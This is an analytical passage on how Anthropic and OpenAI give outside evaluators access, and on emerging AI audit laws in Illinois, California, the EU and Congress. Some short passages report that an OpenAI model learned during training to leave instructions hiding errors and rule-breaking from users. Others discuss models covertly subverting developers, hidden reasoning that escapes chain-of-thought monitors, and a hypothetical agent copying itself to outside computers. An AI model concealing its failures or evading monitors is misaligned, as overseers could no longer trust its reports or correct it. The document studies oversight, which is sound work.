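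Press accounts differ on whether Anthropic can withhold sensitive information from METR entirely or only redact it from METR's reports. Most name three sensitive categories, which are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the underlying design of the network). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News say Anthropic can redact these from METR's reports. The longer Reuters story says they are off limits to METR altogether. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* agrees with Reuters, and so does The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, though it names only architecture among the categories that employees should not share.

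The evidence better supports the reading that Anthropic can withhold architectural details from METR, not just stop METR from publishing them. METR could still use details it can't publish to reach its conclusions, but if it never sees them, it may not know that its conclusions are wrong. Clubic's account, the most detailed, describes separate limits on what employees may show METR and what Anthropic may cut from a report. Anthropic's reason for the first limit is that evaluators may also work for other companies, so architectural details could leak. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such information after an internal approval when the stakes justify it.

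Excluding customer data and lawyers' advice is easy to defend, because METR could learn most of what it needs about Anthropic's safety practices without reading either. Excluding architecture is harder to defend, because it affects which safety checks can work. Evaluators rely on a model's written chain of thought to catch it planning something harmful, and that check would be less reliable if the architecture let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. METR might find nothing harmful in a transcript and be unable to tell how much reasoning was missing from it. Anthropic's approval process could solve this, but Anthropic decides when the stakes are high enough to use it.

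The agreement also restricts how METR works. The six researchers have signed binding confidentiality terms and are separated from the rest of METR. Even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work. This protects Anthropic's secrets without preventing METR from evaluating other companies, but the six cannot easily ask colleagues outside the group to check an uncertain result.

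Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks because a bank understands its own risks better than any outside observer. The company concedes the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner reports to an authority with legal powers over the bank, while METR can report and publish but cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made a more practical objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, while METR has six people to read a frontier lab's internal records and design their own tests. Krell has no inside knowledge of the agreement, and his firm sells security services. Still, six people with broad access could plausibly run short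 of time and leave most of the company unexamined, even if Anthropic keeps every promise in the text.

The METR agreement comes fairly close to Amodei's pledge. METR has something like employee access, a right to publish and permission to examine the company's practices and incidents, and press reports give no end date. The agreement falls short mainly because it excludes some categories and lets Anthropic redact, and the power to redact can matter even if the excluded categories are narrow. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. Anthropic redacted important findings from the second review, which covered automated research. METR lists both as external reviews and does not attribute either to the embedded team, so the redactions may have followed different rules from those in the agreement.

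### Anthropic's lower tiers and the choice of Faculty

Anthropic is developing three tiers of terms for evaluators, and METR's terms are in the top tier. At the lowest tier, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle tier, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge publicly. The top tier adds access like an employee's, with similar publication rights.

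SecureBio, which ranks lowest, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It previously published a pilot review of the report before that one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. Full publication is also most dangerous in biology, because a detailed account of how a model helps to make a pathogen could help someone make one.

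That danger would justify letting Anthropic remove the hazardous details, but not letting it block the whole report. The middle tier already combines redaction with a right to publish, so Anthropic evidently thinks this can work. Anthropic says it requires approval of new evaluators' reports because it is unfamiliar with those evaluators. That is plausible for a firm that has never tested a Claude model, but less so for one whose review has already been published.

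The bottom tier falls short of "without editorial control" on any reading. It is less clear whether it breaks Amodei's pledge, because his essay asked each company to give a team of evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic has done with METR, and he did not promise every evaluator the same terms. Readers of a future Anthropic report that describes an evaluation as "independent evaluation" will still need to know which tier the evaluator was in.

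The press has not reported which tier Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will join. In September Anthropic announced Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, but said the two were still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. The planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and assessments of whether models act as intended. In October Anthropic said all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

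The obvious objection to this choice is that Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has a separate business promoting Anthropic's tools. If Faculty published a damaging assessment of Claude, it would be criticising a product that Accenture recommends to clients. The evaluators' public letter calls for no major business dealings between evaluator and developer. According to Clubic's summary, Anthropic's own criteria bar evaluators from owning a stake in the company or depending on it financially or operationally.

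Anthropic could reply that a firm as large as Accenture does not depend on any single partner. A small nonprofit that exists to evaluate frontier models might fear losing access more. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, and that this makes independence and transparency "critical". These points do not remove the conflict of interest, but Faculty could reduce it by disclosing the commercial relationship in each report and explaining who at Accenture can influence the work.

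### OpenAI's rules for assessors

OpenAI published its protocols on 16 November and named the first four assessors. It developed the protocols with the assessors' input and says the norms for such work are still unsettled. The initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They complement OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a given use.

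Each engagement starts with an agreed scope, and OpenAI then decides what access the evaluation needs. Assessors may get checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with responsible staff. OpenAI says they receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". This differs from the employee-like access Altman promised, under which an evaluator can see whatever comparable staff see unless the company has a reason to exclude it. At OpenAI, material is outside the assessment unless the agreement includes it.

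Apollo Research has disclosed the most about how these rules work. Its access covers only the agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or threatens intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because doing so would protect its image. That excludes the worst reason for a refusal, but an assessor will find it hard to tell whether a particular refusal really protects intellectual property, because OpenAI is withholding the material needed to check.

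OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest people. Boise State Public Radio reported that if someone outside this approved group approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the assessor's team. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.

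Apollo can publish its conclusions without OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for those conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

OpenAI's power to redact "confidential information" is potentially much wider than Anthropic's, which applies only to categories fixed in advance, though neither company's practice yet shows how much wider. For example, if Apollo found that a checkpoint had learned to conceal failed tests, and did so more often after OpenAI changed the scoring of a training task, Apollo could report that training had encouraged concealment. But OpenAI could plausibly call the task, the scoring method and the measured rates confidential. Readers would then have the conclusion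 and an explanation of how the redactions weakened the case for it, but would have to trust Apollo about the redacted evidence.

Under the attestation rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has independent evidence. The rule has a decent rationale, since people misremember things and a casual remark can be wrong or out of date. How much the rule limits Apollo's reporting depends on Apollo's other access. If an engineer says that a monitor often misses a certain behaviour, Apollo can check the monitoring system and publish what it finds. If a manager says that the company rushed a decision to use a model internally, the only evidence may be in messages that Apollo cannot read. If OpenAI then declined to confirm the remark, Apollo could publish the refusal but not the claim.

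### The four OpenAI assessments

Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They are testing whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Apollo calls this subversion. It has divided the work into four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert
- strong tests and adversarial attempts do not bring out subversion
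- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the safeguards could detect the reasoning behind it

The first claim matters because models may learn deception from their rewards. OpenAI had reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and rule-breaking from the user. To trace such behaviour, Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and study results from reinforcement learning runs, including the available reasoning and the rewards that followed. It also gets relevant code and training data, records of OpenAI's interventions in training, flagged behaviour, and computing power for its own experiments. This access could let Apollo check whether an unwanted behaviour appeared before or after a particular change in the rewards.

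Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will set out the methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions the team could not assess. The limitations may be the most useful part for judging OpenAI's terms, since they should show where the agreed access was insufficient.

The third claim is very ambitious, because one convincing transcript could refute it and a search that found none would still not prove it. With access limited to selected models and periods, Apollo can support the claim only for the material it examined, not for all of OpenAI's internal use.

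In its alignment assessment, METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can revise its searches and experiments as it learns more, so the terms are good within that run. But a clean result would provide little evidence about smaller runs, or about models doing unusual work with different tools. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey.

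OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope. OpenAI intends it to be broader than the three-week exercise whose results METR published in October. Nathan Calvin, quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, called the details of the METR collaboration "extremely narrow" but described the four collaborations as reasonable if they lead to better ones.

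Transluce, another research lab that evaluates AI models, has six weeks to examine the alignment tests OpenAI runs on a model after the main stage of training. It asks whether these tests are good and cover the right behaviours. It gets access to selected public and unreleased models, test results, supporting data, safety case documents and researchers who can explain them. Because Transluce is partly reviewing OpenAI's own evaluation process, it could discover that a reassuring score comes from a weak test. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

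That exclusion covers the models outsiders know least about. Anyone can try a public model and publish what they find, while only OpenAI staff and the assessors they invite can test an internal one. OpenAI has reasons to keep unreleased products secret, and Transluce's work may still lead it to fix a problem, but the public won't learn of that problem from Transluce.

OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow this with about eight more weeks in early 2027, covering more models and giving Transluce deeper access to the evaluations. Transluce would then also learn how evaluation results influence decisions to release a model. The first assessment will not provide that information, which matters because a company can run excellent tests and ignore the results.

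Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help debug unwanted behaviour. Because they analyse model internals, they have a form of white-box access absent from the published descriptions of the other engagements. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of them.

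Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and that seems right. A contractor can make a model safer by helping the developer find faults, but an auditor has to tell outsiders about faults the developer has not fixed. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable as an independent company. If the report is right, Goodfire gave up a lot of money to stay outside OpenAI, which is some evidence of independent motives. But the published plan still makes OpenAI the main recipient of Goodfire's findings.

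### The two sets of terms side by side

OpenAI has four assessors asking different questions, so the table below gives Apollo's more detailed terms where the others have no published equivalent.

| | Anthropic's agreement with METR | OpenAI's first four engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | Subversion (Apollo); misbehaviour in one training run (METR); quality of alignment tests (Transluce); monitoring and debugging of training (Goodfire) |
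| Records | Internal tools and systems roughly equal to those of the risk teams; customer data, privileged material and architecture appear to be excluded | Selected models, checkpoints, data and monitoring records, according to the engagement |
| Staff contact | Staff encouraged to share information as with a colleague | For Apollo, employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months (Apollo); six weeks, with about eight more planned (Transluce); no length reported for METR or Goodfire |
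| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may dispute redactions in public | Confidential information, including evidence; for Apollo, not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Escalation | Public objection to redactions; no route to the board or a government reported | Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused an attestation and explain the effect of redactions; no route to the board or a government reported |

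On paper, Anthropic's agreement is broader and gives METR freer contact with staff. OpenAI has engaged more organisations on detailed terms, and it may get better answers to some questions by dividing them among specialists. However, four specialists can still miss problems that fall between their subjects, whereas METR can follow a lead at Anthropic from a training problem to a manager's decision about it.

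The last row is the weakest for both companies. Suppose the METR team at Anthropic discovers that an agent has been copying itself to outside computers. The team could tell its contacts and eventually publish. An employee could at least report the discovery to a manager, but the published accounts don't describe a route for the team like the one GovAI recommends, through a named senior employee to the board.

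A comparison of texts can establish who may refuse a request and whose permission an evaluator needs to publish, but not how often a company uses those powers or how long a researcher waits for a password. In practice, a company might be more helpful than its terms suggest, or slower and more obstructive. For example, the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the first set that a reader could not have found by reading any contract.

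### Slack, approved employees and OpenAI's own commitments

Critics of OpenAI's terms focus on what an ordinary employee could do but an assessor cannot. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI's individual descriptions support her reading. They list researchers who can provide context for Apollo and Transluce, but not for METR or Goodfire. However, the protocols mention discussions with staff in general terms, so METR and Goodfire may have some contact too.

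Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators by telling them what they are missing. This is also the best argument for giving assessors access to Slack. A policy describes how OpenAI intends to handle an alarm, but messages sent on the night of an alarm might show that two engineers disagreed about whether to respond. Without Slack, assessors have to rely on what people remember and are willing to repeat.

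Slack access also has drawbacks. Company messages contain personal matters, legal advice and details of unrelated products, and employees who know that an outsider is reading may become less candid. A company could reduce these problems by opening only the channels where staff discuss training, monitoring and safety incidents. OpenAI has already given an outsider at least limited use of its Slack. Tomek Korbak, the company's former contact for evaluators, told The Wall Street Journal that he had communicated over OpenAI's internal Slack with Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR had contracted to help with the Hugging Face investigation. This doesn't mean that Greenblatt could browse everyone's conversations, but it suggests that excluding outsiders completely is a choice rather than a technical necessity.

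Mowshowitz objects more broadly that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers this check an embedded evaluator's main job, and it was central to Amodei's September proposal. He is right that the assessments' stated questions don't cover it, though the assessors may come across some of the evidence. METR will see what the monitors flagged in one training run, and Transluce may later learn how test results affect releases. But no assessor is assigned to go through OpenAI's published commitments and check whether staff carried out each one. That would require internal policies, records of decisions and interviews with the people responsible, some of whom might not want to be interviewed.

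Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, defended the programme on X. She said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones most important for checking key safety claims. This is a fair description of the technical access, since an assessor can do a lot with checkpoints, training data and reward records that no ChatGPT user could. The critics' complaints are mostly about access to people and decisions.

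OpenAI's other defence, that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, is accurate, and the company says it expects to deepen these relationships over time. But by November it had several drafts available, including GovAI's recommendations, the evaluators' minimum conditions and METR's proposals, and Anthropic had announced its own terms a month earlier. The lack of a standard explains why OpenAI had to choose its terms, but not why it chose narrower ones than Altman had promised.

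A pilot is a sensible place to start, and the planned second stage with Transluce makes the promise of deeper access somewhat more credible. Altman's pledge had no timetable, so OpenAI can still fulfil it, but the negotiations had given Mikita Balesni little reason to expect that it would. He wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors bargain over small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and "Nobody had a good answer".

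### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

The dispute began with model architecture. During the summer, Balesni argued inside OpenAI against designs that would prevent people from reading a model's reasoning. He and Korbak had co-led a 2025 paper on the same danger, with co-authors from several leading AI companies. In August, he and colleagues wrote a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni says that after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it, he shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt, who had drafted a similar proposal.

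On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, the company began investigating the leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

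Korbak says OpenAI told him only verbally that he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job", in a post printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information.

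OpenAI says it fired them for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, and that raising safety concerns had nothing to do with it. In a 9 October statement, it referred to a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the company told NPR each had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling extended beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself.

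Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers have an obvious interest in having their version believed, although nobody disputes that Korbak was METR's contact. METR declined to comment. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later, so the fear that it would use the firings to end that relationship has not come true.

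The researchers also feared that former colleagues would stop talking to outsiders. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that people still at the company had said they were afraid to talk to them. His account is second-hand, and OpenAI replies that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations and that it is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. Even employees who doubt parts of the researchers' story could become cautious if they know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information and are unsure what they may say to an assessor.

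Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Apollo's terms with OpenAI provide one, so approved employees can talk to Apollo with less risk of misunderstanding. The rule is least helpful to employees outside the approved group who notice a problem and don't want a manager to know they raised it. METR had proposed private staff interviews for such cases, but Apollo's terms require its assessors to involve OpenAI before that conversation can proceed.

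## Audit duties in AI law and the room they leave

METR and Apollo see what Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to show them. A law could entitle auditors to that access, and Illinois has come closest to this in the United States. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither state requires an independent audit.

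### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit duty to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

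From 1 January 2028, the company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the framework rules. The duty to have a framework starts on the same day. The audit clause sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a developer could apparently hire an auditor in December 2028 and publish its first report well into 2029.

The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, payment may not depend on the result, and the auditor must have experience employing or contracting with frontier safety experts. These rules would stop a company from hiring a firm it partly owns, but it is less clear whether they cover commercial ties like Accenture's with Anthropic. No state agency approves the choice, so a developer that receives a harsh report can hire a different auditor the following year.

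Miles Brundage, who led the paper that proposed the four assurance levels, now runs AVERI, a research institute that endorsed the Illinois bill. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a research digest, reports that he has suggested pooled industry funding for audits, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". AVERI takes no cash from frontier developers but accepts free use of their models.

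Auditors in Illinois are entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The clause does not mention running the models or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that both are necessary to check a claim about monitoring, and a developer could reply that logs and policies are enough. The developer may also require auditors to read documents on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. On-site review sensibly protects secrets, but an auditor comparing hundreds of alarms with the company's response to each will struggle without notes.

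The law bars retaliation against employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a danger or a violation to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That list omits the outside auditor, so an OpenAI researcher who took a concern to the attorney general would have clearer protection under this law than one who took it to the auditor.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. A bad report does not itself trigger a penalty. The attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company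 with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million penalty is 0.03% of that revenue.

### Eight days in May

The Illinois audit clause changed a good deal between two amendments that the bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed on 11 and 19 May. The earlier text is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). The Senate passed the bill with the later wording, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments.

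| | 11 May | 19 May |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| What the auditor reports | Every instance of noncompliance it identifies | Whether the developer "substantially complied", and any material deviations |
| Access | Unredacted materials, as necessary | All materials reasonably necessary, subject to the developer's security rules |
| What state officials can see on request | The report, minus only what federal law requires the developer to remove | The report, minus trade secrets and other permitted redactions |
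| Who may audit | A third party that follows best practices | A third party with proven competence, no financial interest in the developer and no pay tied to results |
| What the auditor discloses about its work | A signature certifying the results | Also its staff, conflicts of interest, methods and the kind of information it reviewed |

The last two rows make the audit stronger. The change from "instances" to "material deviations" could strengthen or weaken it. Financial auditors also concentrate on material errors, and a report that listed every late form might make the one important failure hard to find. But someone paid by the developer now has to decide which deviations are material.

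The new redaction rule is harder to defend. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework or skipping its audit, and under the first draft that office could have read almost the whole report. Now it has to decide whether to sue using a report that the developer has redacted. It may be able to obtain the rest in an investigation or a lawsuit, but it would first need a reason to start one. Protecting trade secrets doesn't require these redactions, since the law already exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests.

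The documents do not show who wanted each change. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the amendments followed recommendations and requests from the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. It does not match them to particular clauses, so it would be unfair to say that Anthropic asked for the delay or the wider redactions. It is fairly clear, though, that the bill's competence rule for auditors is connected to a complaint from the Senate Republican leader, John Curran. He said on 13 May that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor, and the rule was in the bill six days later.

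Trade groups wanted more than a delay. NetChoice told a House committee in *NC Testimony opposing Illinois SB 315* (2026) that even the 2028 date was unrealistic, because neither developers nor the auditing profession could meet the requirement. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, objected to the cost. The $500 million threshold exempts most startups for now, but the network's director argued that it will cover more companies as the industry grows.

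The audit clause stayed in the bill despite these objections. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said lawmakers had looked for capable auditors and found both small specialist firms and large accounting firms, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout, and the House passed it 110–0.

### California's missing clause

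California nearly adopted an audit duty first. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they were following their own safety protocols. The auditor would have had access to any materials reasonably necessary, and the results would have gone to the attorney general. The law Governor Newsom signed in 2025 has no audit requirement.

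*SB 813* (2026), an analysis by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that two other bills also lost their audit requirements. Early versions of a bill on bias in health care AI and another on companion chatbots required independent audits, but later versions did not. The staff do not identify who asked for the audit requirement to be cut from SB 53. As a possible explanation for the pattern, they quote a letter that the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups wrote about a different bill. The groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and argued that nobody could rely on audit results without professional standards and certified auditors.

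That objection has some force, but accepting it can keep an audit duty from ever starting. Few firms will train frontier auditors while no law requires anyone to hire them. In September 2026, California tried to build the profession before creating the duty. On the same day, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors, and SB 813, which lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI risks.

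Neither law fills the gap that SB 53 left. SB 813 does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework. A 2025 version of AB 1405 defined a "covered audit" as one that another state law required, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*. Under that definition, the registry would have had nothing to regulate at first, because California had not enacted any independent audit requirement for AI as of July 2026.

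The June version of SB 813 was also voluntary, but it was more ambitious. A seven-member state commission would have written one standard for whether an AI system met legal requirements and another, for "advanced safety", on whether its level of risk was appropriate given its uses and the harm it could do. The final law drops the commission and both standards. Instead, a state agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for choosing verifiers based on their qualifications, and applicants for that role propose their own benchmarks and methods.

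The California Chamber of Commerce had argued that seven people could not have enough expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI. The committee's staff suggested adding staff or using working groups, and the final law uses working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The changes fit the Chamber's objection, but this does not prove that the Chamber caused them.

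The two laws may still prove useful. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that they are a first step towards future audit requirements, and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". If California imposes an audit duty, developers will find it harder to claim that there are no qualified auditors.

### Brussels can inspect for itself

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to inspect general-purpose AI models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a model's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to determine compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry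 out the evaluation and ask for access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

The EU AI Act has no revenue test. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could face a $300 million fine, a hundred times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation.

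As written, this is the strongest audit right in any of these laws, because the company neither chooses nor pays the examiner. But the Commission does not have to use it. No article requires the Commission to evaluate a given model every year or to publish its findings. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, so there is little track record. A well-run company could comply for years by sending documents that satisfy the AI Office, without an official ever testing its models.

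The commitment to regular outside testing comes from the EU's voluntary code of practice, which signatories can use to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Signatories choose their own evaluators and must give them "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues interpret this to mean that access can be as limited as black-box testing.

The code also has two exceptions. A signatory can go without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. Both are reasonable in principle, because retesting every minor update would waste scarce evaluators' time and qualified evaluators may not be available. But the developer makes the first judgement about whether either exception applies, and it may make qualified evaluators harder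 to recruit by offering very short contracts or harsh publication terms.

New technology could weaken the security argument for shallow access. In August, AVERI tested a Google model inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that hid the test questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. MINT reports that the method should slow computing by less than 5%, and that most of the cost came from legal agreements and code review. The model was small enough to fit on a single chip, and some of Google's code remained closed to inspection. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so the experiment provides more evidence about access than about publication.

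### The federal bill and the laws it would replace

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act in Congress. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* describes the bill's three tiers of developer. Companies in the lowest tier would publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, and those in the middle tier would also need an annual compliance audit. The largest would have to retain a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

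Licensing would deal with Curran's neighbour, and it would give a government body some power over auditors who are lenient with their clients. The two representatives' June discussion draft went further in some ways than July's bill, which requires only the top tier to hire a licensed verifier. According to the California committee's analysis, the draft would have required every large frontier developer to retain one twice a year. The verifier would have judged whether the company's framework was adequate and whether the company followed it, with timely access to unredacted materials, records and personnel.

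The bill would also override state laws on third-party auditing. Transformer reported that several AI safety commentators had warned that the state laws would fall before the federal system was ready to replace them. By contrast, Illinois's law lets developers follow a federal regime instead only if that regime includes independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. If Congress passed the bill as introduced, the only audit duty any state has enacted could disappear before anyone had carried out an audit under it.

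The table lists the terms of the four regimes that provide for outside examination. California and New York have no entry because neither requires outside examination.

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | EU code of practice | Frontier Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Companies that sign, for models with systemic risk | Large developers; stricter rules for the very largest |
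| Who picks and pays | The developer | The Commission | The developer | The developer; the very largest must choose a licensed verifier |
| What the examiner sees | Materials reasonably necessary | Documents, the model and source code, on request | "Appropriate" access | Unredacted materials, records and staff (June draft) |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | No duty to publish findings | Summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk | Periodic reports of aggregate findings (June draft) |
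| Start | January 2028 | Enforcement since August 2026 | Enforcement since August 2026 | Introduced July 2026 |
| After a bad finding | The attorney general may sue | Fines, and powers to restrict a model | The Commission may investigate | Possible referral for enforcement (June draft) |

### Following the framework and being safe

Under SB 315, auditors check whether a developer did what the law and its own framework required. They can reach a different result from an audit of whether the developer's systems are acceptably safe, because the law lets the company decide most of what its framework says. Developers must describe their approach to ten subjects, including cybersecurity, internal use and the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous, but they set those thresholds themselves.

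Two hypothetical developers have monitoring systems that each raise 10,000 alarms a year about their own AI agents. The first developer promises that staff will review every alarm within an hour. Its staff review 9,700 on time and 300 late. The second promises to review alarms "as appropriate", and its staff review 5,000 and ignore the rest. An auditor could report a material deviation at the first company, and the attorney general could then seek a penalty, but the second company could well pass its audit.

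Letting developers set their own thresholds creates the same opening. A framework might treat a model as dangerous in biology only if complete novices, with the model's help, can complete every laboratory step of making a pathogen. If the developer runs that trial, the novices fail, a senior manager signs the result and the company publishes an accurate summary, an auditor could find nothing wrong. Yet the same model might supply a trained biologist with the one step he was missing. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons, but the law does not require the developer to set its threshold at that level.

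The law limits this somewhat. Developers may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the second company would risk breaking the law if it advertised rigorous monitoring. Frameworks are public, so critics can compare "within an hour" with "as appropriate". A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, and a good auditor might point out that "as appropriate" is impossible to check. But none of this requires a company to write a demanding framework, and the risk of a fine gives its lawyers a reason to prefer a vague one.

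There is still a good case for starting with compliance audits. An auditor can compare a developer's promises with its logs and reach a conclusion that another auditor would probably share, but experts still disagree about how to measure whether a frontier model is safe. TechNet complained that even the Illinois audit would force private firms into "highly subjective determinations", and that complaint would be much stronger against a full safety audit. A developer choosing among auditors with different ideas of safety would also have a strong incentive to pick the most lenient one.

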